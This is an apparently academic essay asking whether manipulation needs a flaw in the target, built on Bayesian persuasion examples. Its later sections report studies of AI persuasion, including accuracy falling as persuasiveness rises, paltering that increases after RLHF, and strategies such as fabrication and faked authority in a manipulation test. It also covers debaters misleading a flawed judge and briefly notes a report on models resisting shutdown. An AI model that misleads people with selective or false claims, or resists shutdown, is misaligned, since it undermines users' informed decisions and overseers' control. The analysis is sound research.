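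The alternative is to judge a reasoner by the best that something with its limits could do. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that the mathematics of computable quantities can make Bayesian theory fit more realistic agents without making it less general. By this kind of standard, Leung's voter has no flaw, because she makes the best possible use of what she remembers. Demski's reasoner is harder to judge, because Eisenstat's prior shows that some computable reasoners resist manipulation better than others. However, none that he describes can fully work out what a clever speaker has left out.

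An evidential agent with unlimited memory and computing power would still pay for the letter, so whether the agent who pays has a flaw depends on which decision theory is correct. Imprecise credences needn't come from a lack of computing power either. Some philosophers think they are the right response to sparse evidence, and on that view the woman who turned down the bet had the credences she should have had.

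Demski is less worried about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves. A computer that searches for proofs has to go through them in some order, and a bad order can move its credences around just as a troll would.

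## Is an agent manipulated if it knows how it is being steered?

The prosecutor's judge has none of the limits that made Demski's reasoner or Leung's voter vulnerable. She can compute anything, forgets nothing, and knows both what the prosecutor wants and how he designed his investigation. Yet because of that design, she convicts 300 innocent people in every thousand cases. No mistake of hers explains these convictions, so whether he manipulated her depends on what manipulation is.

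Economists' use of the word "manipulate" proves little here, although they often write as if the answer were obviously yes. *Preparing a (quantum) belief system* (2017) describes the starting point of Bayesian persuasion as the idea that "one can manipulate rational people's behavior" by acting on their beliefs. Artemov and Prud'homme even call a true announcement of one's own next move "epistemic manipulation". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some social scientists use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence", with no more disapproval than when we say that a pilot manipulates the controls. The harder question is whether the judge could complain of being manipulated.

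### The transparency test

Many tricks stop working once the target understands them. This suggests a transparency test, under which influence is not manipulative if it would still work once the target knew how it works. The prosecutor's influence easily passes this test, because the judge knew from the start how it worked, and further reflection would not change whom she convicts.

The test is related to the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He offers this as a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so influence that doesn't depend on ignorance of the method may still be manipulative. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and the nagging may still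 work. The recovering alcoholic in Klenk's example knows exactly why her colleague keeps offering her drinks.

One could repair the test by requiring the target to reason well. Influence would then be innocent if a rational person who understood it would still respond to it. This handles the alcoholic, whose knowledge doesn't cure her addiction. But the repaired test counts anything that works on an informed ideal agent as innocent. That is very nearly the vulnerability claim itself, so the test can't independently support that claim. It also counts Irving's sulk as innocent when it is bad enough that Tonya is right to give in, and many people would call that emotional blackmail.

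The phrase "how it works" is ambiguous too. The judge knows the method, but she doesn't know which of the 600 people it implicates are innocent. If she did, she would acquit half of them. Knowing the method fully protects a target only if she can work out the missing information from it. A buyer can do this when she knows that a silent seller could have proved the quality of his goods, but the judge can't, because the prosecutor designed an investigation in which 300 innocent people look exactly like the guilty.

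### Openly using someone's reasoning

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a simpler defence of people like the prosecutor. *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (Kamphorst and Kalis, 2014) reports his argument in *Erasmus* (2012) that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative so long as her rationality is involved. Kamphorst and Kalis reply that this is incomplete at best. Other people can manipulate the many factors that weigh implicitly on a rational decision, and these factors affect which reasons the person ends up endorsing. An appeal to rationality alone therefore can't separate manipulation from "mere influence".

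Only part of this reply applies to an ideal agent. Tiredness or clever wording may change how a person weighs the reasons available to her, but it wouldn't change how an ideal agent weighs them. Other factors, such as which tests somebody ran, determine which reasons are available, and an ideal agent is as exposed to these as anyone. Dennett's criterion also counts far too much influence as non-manipulative. It would clear the false adviser in Gorin's Trust Me case, because he relied on his victim's rationality for two months.

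Mitchell and Douglas write that views like Dennett's often rest on the thought that an audience can still make up its own mind if an influencer uses only rational persuasion. The judge does make up her own mind, but the prosecutor knows in advance what she will decide after each possible result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can always replace an inquiry with one that gives him the same expected payoff and whose results are recommendations that the receiver always follows. The prosecutor could replace his report with a slip of paper marked "convict" or "acquit", and the judge would follow it.

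This fits Cohen's view of manipulation well, since he thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism is part of the concept. But the judge follows the slips only because she can't do better by her own values. If the prosecutor accused 301 innocent people instead of 300, the judge would acquit everyone. A patient who takes whatever a good doctor prescribes may be just as predictable, and we don't think the doctor is operating her. The prosecutor differs from the doctor in being indifferent to the target's reasons, and Gorin and Klenk build their definitions of manipulation around this indifference.

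### Leaving out what she would have wanted to know

The judge would have liked to know who was innocent, and the prosecutor chose an investigation that wouldn't reveal this. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) examines a similar complaint about ordinary argument. In its example, Anna is defending a strongly pro-choice position to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to count them against it, and she doesn't mention them.

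Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions that define it:

- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a thesis.
- She believes that the thesis is true and justified.
- She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves this out because she fears it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

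Breakey argues that this wrongs Bob even if Anna's thesis is true. Bob would naturally want to judge it on all the evidence he considers relevant, and he hasn't agreed to let her choose for him. She also substitutes her reasoning for his and interferes with his control over his own life. On this last point, Breakey draws on George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), which argues that in some decisions it matters both that the choice is right and that it is the person's own.

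Anna hides the facts because of Bob's blind spot, and Breakey writes as if this makes the manipulation necessary. But Anna's method doesn't exploit the blind spot. She could mislead an ideally rational Bob in the same way, as long as he had no reason to suspect her. So if her conduct is manipulation, it is a kind that doesn't need a flaw in the target. She would do more damage if she were wrong and the facts did count against her thesis, and Breakey warns that persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement.

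The judge's case is different because she expects the prosecutor to be partisan. Breakey thinks it is harder to accuse a speaker of manipulation when the listener knows the speaker will hold things back. Jurors, for example, learn that the rules of evidence exclude some facts about a defendant's past. The prosecutor also doesn't meet two other conditions for manipulation. He doesn't believe that everyone he accuses is guilty, and he isn't suppressing anything he knows, because he never finds out who is innocent.

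The first prosecutor's ignorance probably makes little difference to whether he manipulates the judge. A second prosecutor might find out whether each defendant is guilty and follow a published rule of reporting "guilty" for everyone who is guilty and for three in seven of the innocent, chosen by lot. The judge knows the rule, so her credences and verdicts are the same as before. The second prosecutor seems much worse because he wrongs the defendants by getting people convicted whom he knows to be innocent. But he does not seem to do anything more to the judge than the first prosecutor does, so if he manipulates her, the first prosecutor probably does too.

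Breakey's reasons for excusing openly partisan speakers also apply only weakly to the judge. A forewarned listener can treat what he hears with caution, decide whether to engage, and look for other sources. In the basic model, the judge has to rule and has no other source, and caution doesn't help her because she already gives the report exactly the weight it deserves. Breakey adds that an argument that fails one of the five conditions may still be morally wrong, perhaps for the same reasons of autonomy.

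Forewarning is also a matter of degree. In Dye's market, the buyer knows that about 29 per cent of silent sellers are hiding something. She allows for this in her offer, but she has no compelling reason to think that this particular seller is one of them. A receiver can therefore know a sender's method perfectly and still have what Breakey calls "innocent expectations" about the case at hand. Breakey finds similar uncertainty in everyday life, as when someone buys a car from a close friend who sells cars and expects friendship to override the usual sales tactics.

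Tsai's point helps the judge less, because her task is to reach the right verdict, and it matters little whether the verdict feels like her own. Breakey similarly concedes that jurors would agree to limits on what they hear if the limits made their verdicts more accurate. Paternalism is also a different charge from manipulation. It means interfering with someone for her own good, and the prosecutor isn't trying to do the judge any good. Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of what she believes or knows.

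### Worse off than what?

A defender of the prosecutor can also argue that the judge loses nothing, because her verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, as they would have been without his investigation. But we could instead compare her verdicts with those she would reach if the investigator had been impartial and could afford only the fibre test described earlier, which is right nine times out of ten whether or not the defendant is guilty.

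| What would have happened otherwise | Just verdicts | Effect of the prosecutor's design |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 70% | No loss |
| An impartial investigator with the fibre test | 90% | 20 points worse |
| Full disclosure | 100% | 30 points worse |

The model doesn't determine which row gives the right comparison, because that depends on what the prosecutor owed the judge. In *Berger v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court held that a federal prosecutor's duty is to see justice done, not merely to win, which suggests comparing the prosecutor with an impartial investigator. A company that pays for a study of its own product may have had no duty to fund one. If so, the first comparison suits it better, at least as long as the company is honest about the study's design.

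Even if everyone agreed that the judge was no worse off, she might still have been manipulated, because manipulation may sometimes benefit its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She is better off, and he may have been right to do it, but it is still plausible that he should have used some other means if he could.

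### When the truth makes everyone worse off

Harm doesn't prove manipulation either, because a true public announcement can leave a whole group of rational people worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point about insurance in 1971. Suppose a river will flood one of two farms, with equal probability. The spared farmer will have a harvest worth $100 and the other will have nothing. Both dislike risk, so they agree to split the harvest equally, which guarantees each of them $50.

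Suppose a forecaster announces, before the farmers can sign the agreement but too late to save the crops, which farm will flood. The farmer whose land is safe no longer has any reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of $100 or nothing. If each one's utility is the square root of the money received, this gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain $25. Both would have paid to keep the forecaster quiet, although he told the truth and neither of them made a mistake.

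In *Persuading Voters* (2016), Alonso and Câmara study a politician who designs a public experiment before a vote. If voters want different things, she can use different results to win over different majorities. Under simple majority rule, her influence may leave most voters strictly worse off.

Suppose three towns vote on whether to build an incinerator at whichever of their sites a survey finds safest, and each site is equally likely to be chosen. The incinerator would save every town $1 million on waste disposal but do $4 million of damage to the host, leaving it with a net loss of $3 million. If they vote before the survey, each town expects to lose about $333,000, so all three vote no. If a politician who wants the incinerator publishes the survey first, the two towns that weren't chosen vote yes, and the proposal passes wherever the site is. Before the survey, every town would have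 preferred never to see the result.

Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the survey also changes how other people vote. No town could protect itself by not looking at the result, because the other two would still know it. The towns could protect themselves by requiring a unanimous vote. Alonso and Câmara find that a majority of voters may also prefer a stricter voting rule because it can force the politician to provide more information.

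Both examples pass the transparency test. The farmers and the towns can know exactly what will happen and why, and they can't prevent it by reasoning better. But a weather service that publishes its forecast every morning would do the farmers the same harm, and nobody would call that manipulation. If the politician manipulates the towns, it must be because she released the survey early to get a result that all of them would have rejected.

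### A hard bargain

*Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, deals directly with the set-up of Bayesian persuasion. It argues that people who commit in advance to disclosing an experiment and everything it finds can still "predictably manipulate" other people's beliefs and actions to their own advantage. It also discusses epistemic and practical grounds on which it may be permissible to resist such people.

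The judge can't rationally disbelieve the report, but she could ignore it when she rules, and almost as many of her verdicts would be just. Suppose the prosecutor accuses 299 innocent people, so that she strictly prefers to convict everyone he accuses. If she does, he gets 599 convictions, and 701 of her 1,000 verdicts are just. If she ignores the report and acquits everyone, 700 are just.

An ideally rational judge accepts the poor offer of one extra verdict unless she has committed in advance to rejecting such offers, and the person making the offer can count on this. The rationality that protects her from bad arguments also makes her easy to exploit here.

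The judge is like a traveller who reaches the only well in a desert and finds that its owner charges almost as much as the water is worth to the traveller. The traveller knows the terms, reasons well and is slightly better off for paying. He can fairly complain that the owner exploited him, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word. The judge may also be exploited rather than manipulated, which would explain why the prosecutor's conduct looks objectionable even though he hides nothing from her and she makes no mistake.

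The comparison is limited because the well owner doesn't try to change what the traveller believes, whereas the prosecutor steers the judge by arranging what she will believe in each case. His steering would still be manipulation under theories that focus on an influencer's indifference to reasons. But people who think that manipulation must be hidden, or must induce an unjustified belief, can accept that he exploits her and deny that he manipulates her. An openly steered judge is therefore a weaker counterexample to the vulnerability claim than Bob, who doesn't know that Anna is selecting what he hears.

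### Is ignorance a vulnerability?

A defender of the vulnerability claim may accept that Bob and the judge are both manipulated, and say that each has a weakness after all. Bob doesn't know what Anna has left out, and the judge depends on the prosecutor for her evidence. On this view, ignorance or dependence is itself a vulnerability, however well the person reasons.

This is a natural use of "vulnerable". We call a patient vulnerable when she knows no medicine and has to trust a single doctor, without suggesting that she is irrational. This use also fits much of what happens to ideal agents, since the doctor who read the drug firm's leaflet, Dye's buyer and the judge all lacked information that somebody else controlled.

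An obvious objection to the claim that manipulation requires a vulnerability is that everyone with something to learn is then vulnerable. A pupil depends on her teacher, and a stranger asking for directions depends on whoever answers. A defender can fairly reply that the pupil is no counterexample, because the claim doesn't imply that every influence on a vulnerable person is manipulation.

But we learn very little about manipulation from a necessary condition that every finite person meets. Only living people can be murdered, for example, but nobody would offer that as a theory of murder. The original claim was interesting because it located a flaw in the target's reasoning and implied that she could protect herself by correcting it. The new version implies that she would be safe only if she knew everything and depended on no one. Ignorance alone doesn't cover every case. The committee members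 whom the chair steered knew everything relevant about one another, so a defender who thinks they were manipulated has to appeal to their dependence on the chair for the agenda.

A narrower version counts only dependence that the target can't escape. This is an improvement, because senders have less power over an ideal agent who can check for herself or turn to a rival investigator.

"Can't escape" is hard to define. The doctor with the leaflet could have phoned the firm and asked how it chose which trial to report. Suppose she would have got an honest answer. With the numbers used earlier, that answer would be worth only about 2 per cent of the difference in value between prescribing an effective drug and prescribing an ineffective one. If the time and trouble of calling outweigh that, she is right not to call, and the firm can mislead her. So if the firm manipulates her, manipulation doesn't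 require literally inescapable dependence.

The defender could instead call dependence inescapable when escaping isn't worthwhile, but that would make the narrower version as uninformative as the broad one. An ideally rational agent escapes whenever she expects it to be worthwhile, so any dependence she still has would count as inescapable. The narrower version would then apply to every ideal agent whom anyone steers by controlling her information.

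A third version would count only dependence that the sender creates or maintains on purpose. It distinguishes Anna, who keeps Bob from learning certain facts, from a teacher who tries to make her pupils need her less. It also fits the prosecutor, who could have run a fully revealing investigation and chose not to. But this version separates the cases by what the sender does about the target's ignorance, so it no longer implies that anything is wrong with the target.

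## Do AI systems influence people by means that would also work on rational agents?

The judge, the buyers and the voters in the examples so far were mostly assumed to be ideal reasoners. People who talk to chatbots are not, but a chatbot might still persuade them by means that would also work on an ideal reasoner, such as giving them facts they didn't know.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that facts matter a great deal when AI systems persuade people. They don't show that an ideally rational agent would have changed her mind, because a person can be persuaded by facts while ignoring who chose them.

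### Persuasion by information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. A model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between people who had such a conversation and a control group who didn't.

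The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people particularly worry about, added less than half a point on average.

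The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent for models that had their developers' own training. These figures describe differences between conditions, not the share of persuasion that facts produced. They are also correlations, and an instruction that leads a model to make more claims may change its arguments in other ways.

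About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, according to an automated check whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

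### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows effects in percentage points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

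| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After eight more hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

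Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

AI also raised more money in a separate experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

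The effects on political attitudes mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Would an ideal agent have changed her mind?

Participants were very bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

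This isn't in itself evidence of poor reasoning, because an ideal agent who couldn't check the claims would also give the true and the false ones the same weight, like the car buyer who couldn't tell an honest "no" from a lie. She would discount them all by how reliable she thought such claims were.

It is less clear why more claims should persuade an ideal agent. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be likelier to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. An ideal agent would treat length as a sign of strength only if strong cases tended to produce longer lists. If an AI can find 37 claims for either side of an issue, she cannot infer from the number which side is right.

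The average shift in the 2025 study is harder to reconcile with ideal reasoning. If an agent has an accurate idea of what her partner might say, her posterior must on average equal her prior. On a single issue, everyone might still shift the same way because the evidence is one-sided and few people had heard it. That explanation is less plausible for an average shift of about 9 points across a politically balanced set of 707 issues.

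So participants probably gave selected facts too much weight, or underestimated how good a case a language model can make for almost anything. Only the first is a flaw in reasoning, since an ideally rational agent who had never argued with a language model might also underestimate it out of ignorance. The argument isn't conclusive, because whether a person agrees with a policy depends on her values as well as her credences.

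### Language models as senders

Language models can also play the sender and the receiver in persuasion games, where it is easier to work out what an ideal receiver would do. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) puts three textbook problems into ordinary language. In one of them, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every student hired. In theory, the professor does best by recommending all the strong students and half the weak ones, which is the same strategy as the prosecutor's.

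In the verbal version, one language model acts as the professor, reading a description of a student and writing a letter. Another acts as the employer, reading the letter and deciding whether to hire the student. Each side's strategy is an instruction to its model, for example about the tone of the letter. An algorithm repeatedly searches for instructions that would do better against those the other side is using. To represent commitment, Li and colleagues copy the important parts of the professor's instructions into the employer's, so that the employer knows how the professor writes.

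They measure closeness to the theoretical solution by how much the two sides could gain by changing strategy. After ten rounds of searching, this potential gain fell to about 0.1 in a simplified version that turns every letter into "recommend" or "don't recommend". The models came close to the solution, but 0.1 is not negligible when the professor's best possible result is two-thirds of a hire per student. The models did slightly worse when the letters stayed in ordinary language.

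The employer in this game is closer to an ideal receiver than most people, because the algorithm keeps improving its responses. When Li and colleagues fixed the professor's strategy, the employer's model learned the best reply. The results suggest that language models can steer a receiver who responds nearly as well as possible, at least in small games with known payoffs. The courtroom game follows the original less closely because the prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation.

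In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) use a looser set-up. One language model, the sender, argues for a claim, and a second, the receiver, reports its stance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The most persuasive sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved the main receiver by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. Senders relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of their proposals.

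An ideal receiver who shared the sender's prior and always reported the stance nearest to her credence could not have moved by 1.27 points on average. If we put her credence on the same scale, from 1 to 7, her stance is never more than half a point away from it. Her average credence can't change, so her average stance can rise by at most one point. A full one-point rise would require her to always round down by half a point beforehand and up by half a point afterwards.

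Some of the persuasion must therefore have come from faults in how the receivers updated, unless they began with mistaken priors. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers aren't fully rational, and the choice of receiver made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 moved another model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points in a single round. So even when a sender relies mainly on evidence, much of its success can come from the receiver's flaws.

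### True statements that mislead

Some researchers look for misleading truths in what language models write. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, has a category called "pragmatic distortion", which includes citing real sources selectively and quoting accurately but out of context. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) count withholding information as deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression.

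Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often models palter, or mislead by saying true things. In one example, an assistant says an investment fund has had strong returns but leaves out its high risks. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The models acted as shopping assistants that could see information about the products' features, while the shopper could see only the prices.

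Paltering rose by 57.8 per cent after the training, and the loss in the value of shoppers' choices associated with it nearly doubled. This loss was greater than the loss associated with unsupported claims, vague wording or empty rhetoric. But the models were small and are now old. Another language model did the labelling, and human raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

The training also led the assistants to make more false claims, and here we can calculate what an ideal shopper should believe. Before training, one assistant said that a product had the feature the shopper wanted in 87.5 per cent of cases where this was true and 11.8 per cent of cases where it was false. After training, the figures were 97.8 and 67.9 per cent.

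Suppose products are equally likely to have the feature or lack it. When the assistant says a product has it, a shopper who knows these rates should have a credence of 0.88 if the assistant has not yet had the training and 0.59 if it has. A shopper who had dealt only with the earlier version and had no reason to suspect a change would rationally stay at 0.88. The new assistant could often mislead her until she learned how it behaved, even though her reasoning was faultless.

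### A debate before a flawed judge

One proposal for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than we do is to have them debate before a human judge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models such a debate mathematically, without an experiment. The judge in the model is Bayesian except for one flaw, selection neglect.

The AI debaters know the correct answer. They take turns proposing an answer, and each sees the earlier proposals. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds. Each piece of evidence raises the judge's score for the answer it supports, by 1 if that answer is false and by 1 + λ if it is true, where λ is a small number. She picks the answer with the higher score, then randomly picks one of the debaters who proposed it. Each debater's main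 goal is to be the debater she picks.

In one of Sornwanee's theorems, there are two possible answers, λ is positive, and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The debaters all propose the true answer if their number is even and the false one if it is odd.

With two debaters, a disagreement would give each answer the same number of arguments, and the true answer would win because its evidence is slightly stronger. Neither debater can therefore gain by proposing the false answer. With three, an answer with two supporters beats an answer with one, because twice as many arguments outweigh a small difference in strength. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome. It would share the win with one other debater either way and prefers the judge to be wrong, so it chooses the false answer. The second debater will therefore choose the false answer if the first proposes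 the true one, so the first does best to propose the false answer itself.

This result depends heavily on the judge's flaw. A judge who knew λ and allowed for how the debaters choose their evidence would consider the strength of the arguments rather than their number. A single piece of evidence worth 1 + λ would tell her which answer was true. Proposing the true answer would then put a debater on the winning side, so all the debaters would propose it, whether their number was odd or even. Sornwanee's conclusion that the number of debaters matters is therefore a warning about judges who count arguments, and doesn't show that AI debaters could mislead an ideal judge in this way.

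### Telling people how the facts were chosen

The persuasion experiments would tell us more about ideal agents if they varied what people know about the selection of facts. Suppose there are 100 studies of a policy. If the policy works, 60 of them are favourable, and if it doesn't, 40 are. Participants start with a credence of 0.5 that it works, and a chatbot shows each of them three studies. The researchers divide the participants into three groups:

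- They tell one group, truthfully, that the chatbot drew the studies at random. Someone who happens to get three favourable ones should raise her credence to about 0.78.

- They tell another group that the chatbot had to find three favourable studies. It could have done so whether or not the policy works, so these participants should stay at 0.5.

- They tell the last group nothing. What these participants should believe depends on how they think chatbots choose evidence.

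If people who know that the chatbot looked for favourable studies still move to about 0.78, they are failing to account for that selection. If they stay near 0.5 while the uninformed group moves, the chatbot probably persuades the uninformed group only because they don't know its method, and it might also persuade an ideal agent who didn't know it. The question has to be factual, because there is no correct level of agreement with a political opinion to compare people's answers with.

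The two large studies of political persuasion varied what the AI said and how quickly it said it, but not what participants knew about how it chose its facts. The disclosure experiments by Jin and colleagues are more relevant. They give some reason to expect that people don't allow enough for this selection, since many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender withheld information. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. But readers learn from such a label only who wrote the message. To allow for the selection, they would also need to know what the AI had left out, or at least that it had looked for facts on one side.

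## How can manipulation by AI be defined without reference to human flaws?

Anyone who wants to stop AI systems from manipulating people has to decide what counts as manipulation. If manipulation requires a flaw in the target, a chatbot that misleads careful people by choosing which facts to show them doesn't manipulate them. Several definitions that researchers, companies and lawmakers now use leave out this requirement, at least in part.

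### Definitions in research

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of definition. It describes manipulation in general as influencing people by exploiting "vulnerabilities in how they make judgments". But it defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, which requires no flaw in the user's judgment. Suppose a chatbot recommends an insurance policy because its operator earns a commission on it, and hides this from the customer. A perfectly rational customer with no reason to suspect the commission may buy the policy. If she does, the chatbot has manipulated her under the AI definition but not the general one.

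*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models manipulate people over several turns of conversation, defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. Whether that requires a flaw depends on what "interferes" means, so the paper's list of 15 strategies is more informative. At least four of them could work on an ideal agent who had no way to check: fabricating facts, faking authority, bluffing, and posing as neutral while pushing a set conclusion. Flattery needs a flaw, as does making someone doubt what she clearly remembers. "False urgency", which the paper describes as creating groundless panic, doesn't always need one, because a false deadline can also make a calm shopper buy early for the same reason a real deadline would.

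In the test, a second language model plays a user with an assigned personality and weaknesses. The tested model gets a hidden goal and a description of this user under the heading "User Vulnerabilities". The simulated user's instructions give it a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering when the model targets a weakness. Even so, some strategies that don't need a flaw did well. Each extra point for fabrication or faking authority, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a drop of 0.11 to 0.13 in the user's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For emotional blackmail the drop was 0.06. These are correlations from simulated conversations, so they are weak evidence about people.

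Both Yue and colleagues and the European Commission cite Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, who analyse manipulation along four axes, none of which requires a flaw:

- Incentives: the system gets more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
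- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: on one version, she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a definition, because each has problems. They think covertness is probably necessary. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. Guilt trips fit neither description well. Tonya knows why Irving threatens to sulk, but "coercion" seems too strong a word for his threat. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman raise the same difficulty in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) and treat covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails.

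Deception is easier to define precisely than manipulation. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) uses causal models of games to define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. This definition doesn't mention a flaw either, but it is too narrow to define manipulation. Of the 915 leaflets from firms that picked their best trial, 499 were for drugs that worked. Those firms treated the doctor exactly as the other firms did, but they didn't deceive her in this sense because they led her towards a true belief.

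### Company policy

Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that this covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

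This definition doesn't refer to a human flaw, but it also doesn't explain what makes a capability manipulative. Without the word "manipulative", it covers any model that is very good at changing minds about important matters. A health ministry could use such a model to persuade millions of people to get vaccinated by telling them accurate facts. The judgement that this isn't misuse separates it from harmful manipulation.

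*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. This classification suits cases where a person directs a model to manipulate others, but it fits less well when a model has learned to manipulate its users without anyone asking it to.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices outright, including two that concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four things are true of an AI system that someone sells, deploys or uses:

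- It deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if there is also material distortion and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions.

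So only (b) names vulnerabilities. Whether (a) protects people who reason perfectly depends on what counts as an informed decision. According to the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an informed decision requires knowledge of the relevant information, including the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. A person can lack all of this knowledge without reasoning badly. If an AI system wrote the drug firm's leaflets, the doctor would not know about the other four trials, and her patients might suffer. The Commission adds that, under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. Article 5(1)(a) could therefore apply however well she reasoned.

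The Commission still links (a) to flaws, writing that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors". But "typically" allows exceptions, and a situational factor such as a deadline need not be a flaw. To judge whether a technique impairs decisions, authorities should normally consider an average member of the targeted group. This person is modelled on the average consumer of EU law, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions, so (a) can protect both careful and biased people.

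The vulnerabilities in (b) differ from flaws in reasoning. The Commission includes extreme poverty, heavy debt and migration status, but someone who takes an expensive loan to avoid eviction may be choosing the best option she has. A prosperous adult who is easily swayed by framing does have a flaw, but doesn't belong to a group that (b) protects. Loneliness doesn't count under (b) either, though the Commission says (a) may cover its exploitation. The Commission says (b) has no informed-decision test because the vulnerabilities it covers already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions. This is plausible for young children, but not for everyone in debt.

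The requirement of significant harm limits both bans. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), its guidelines are non-binding, and authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice.

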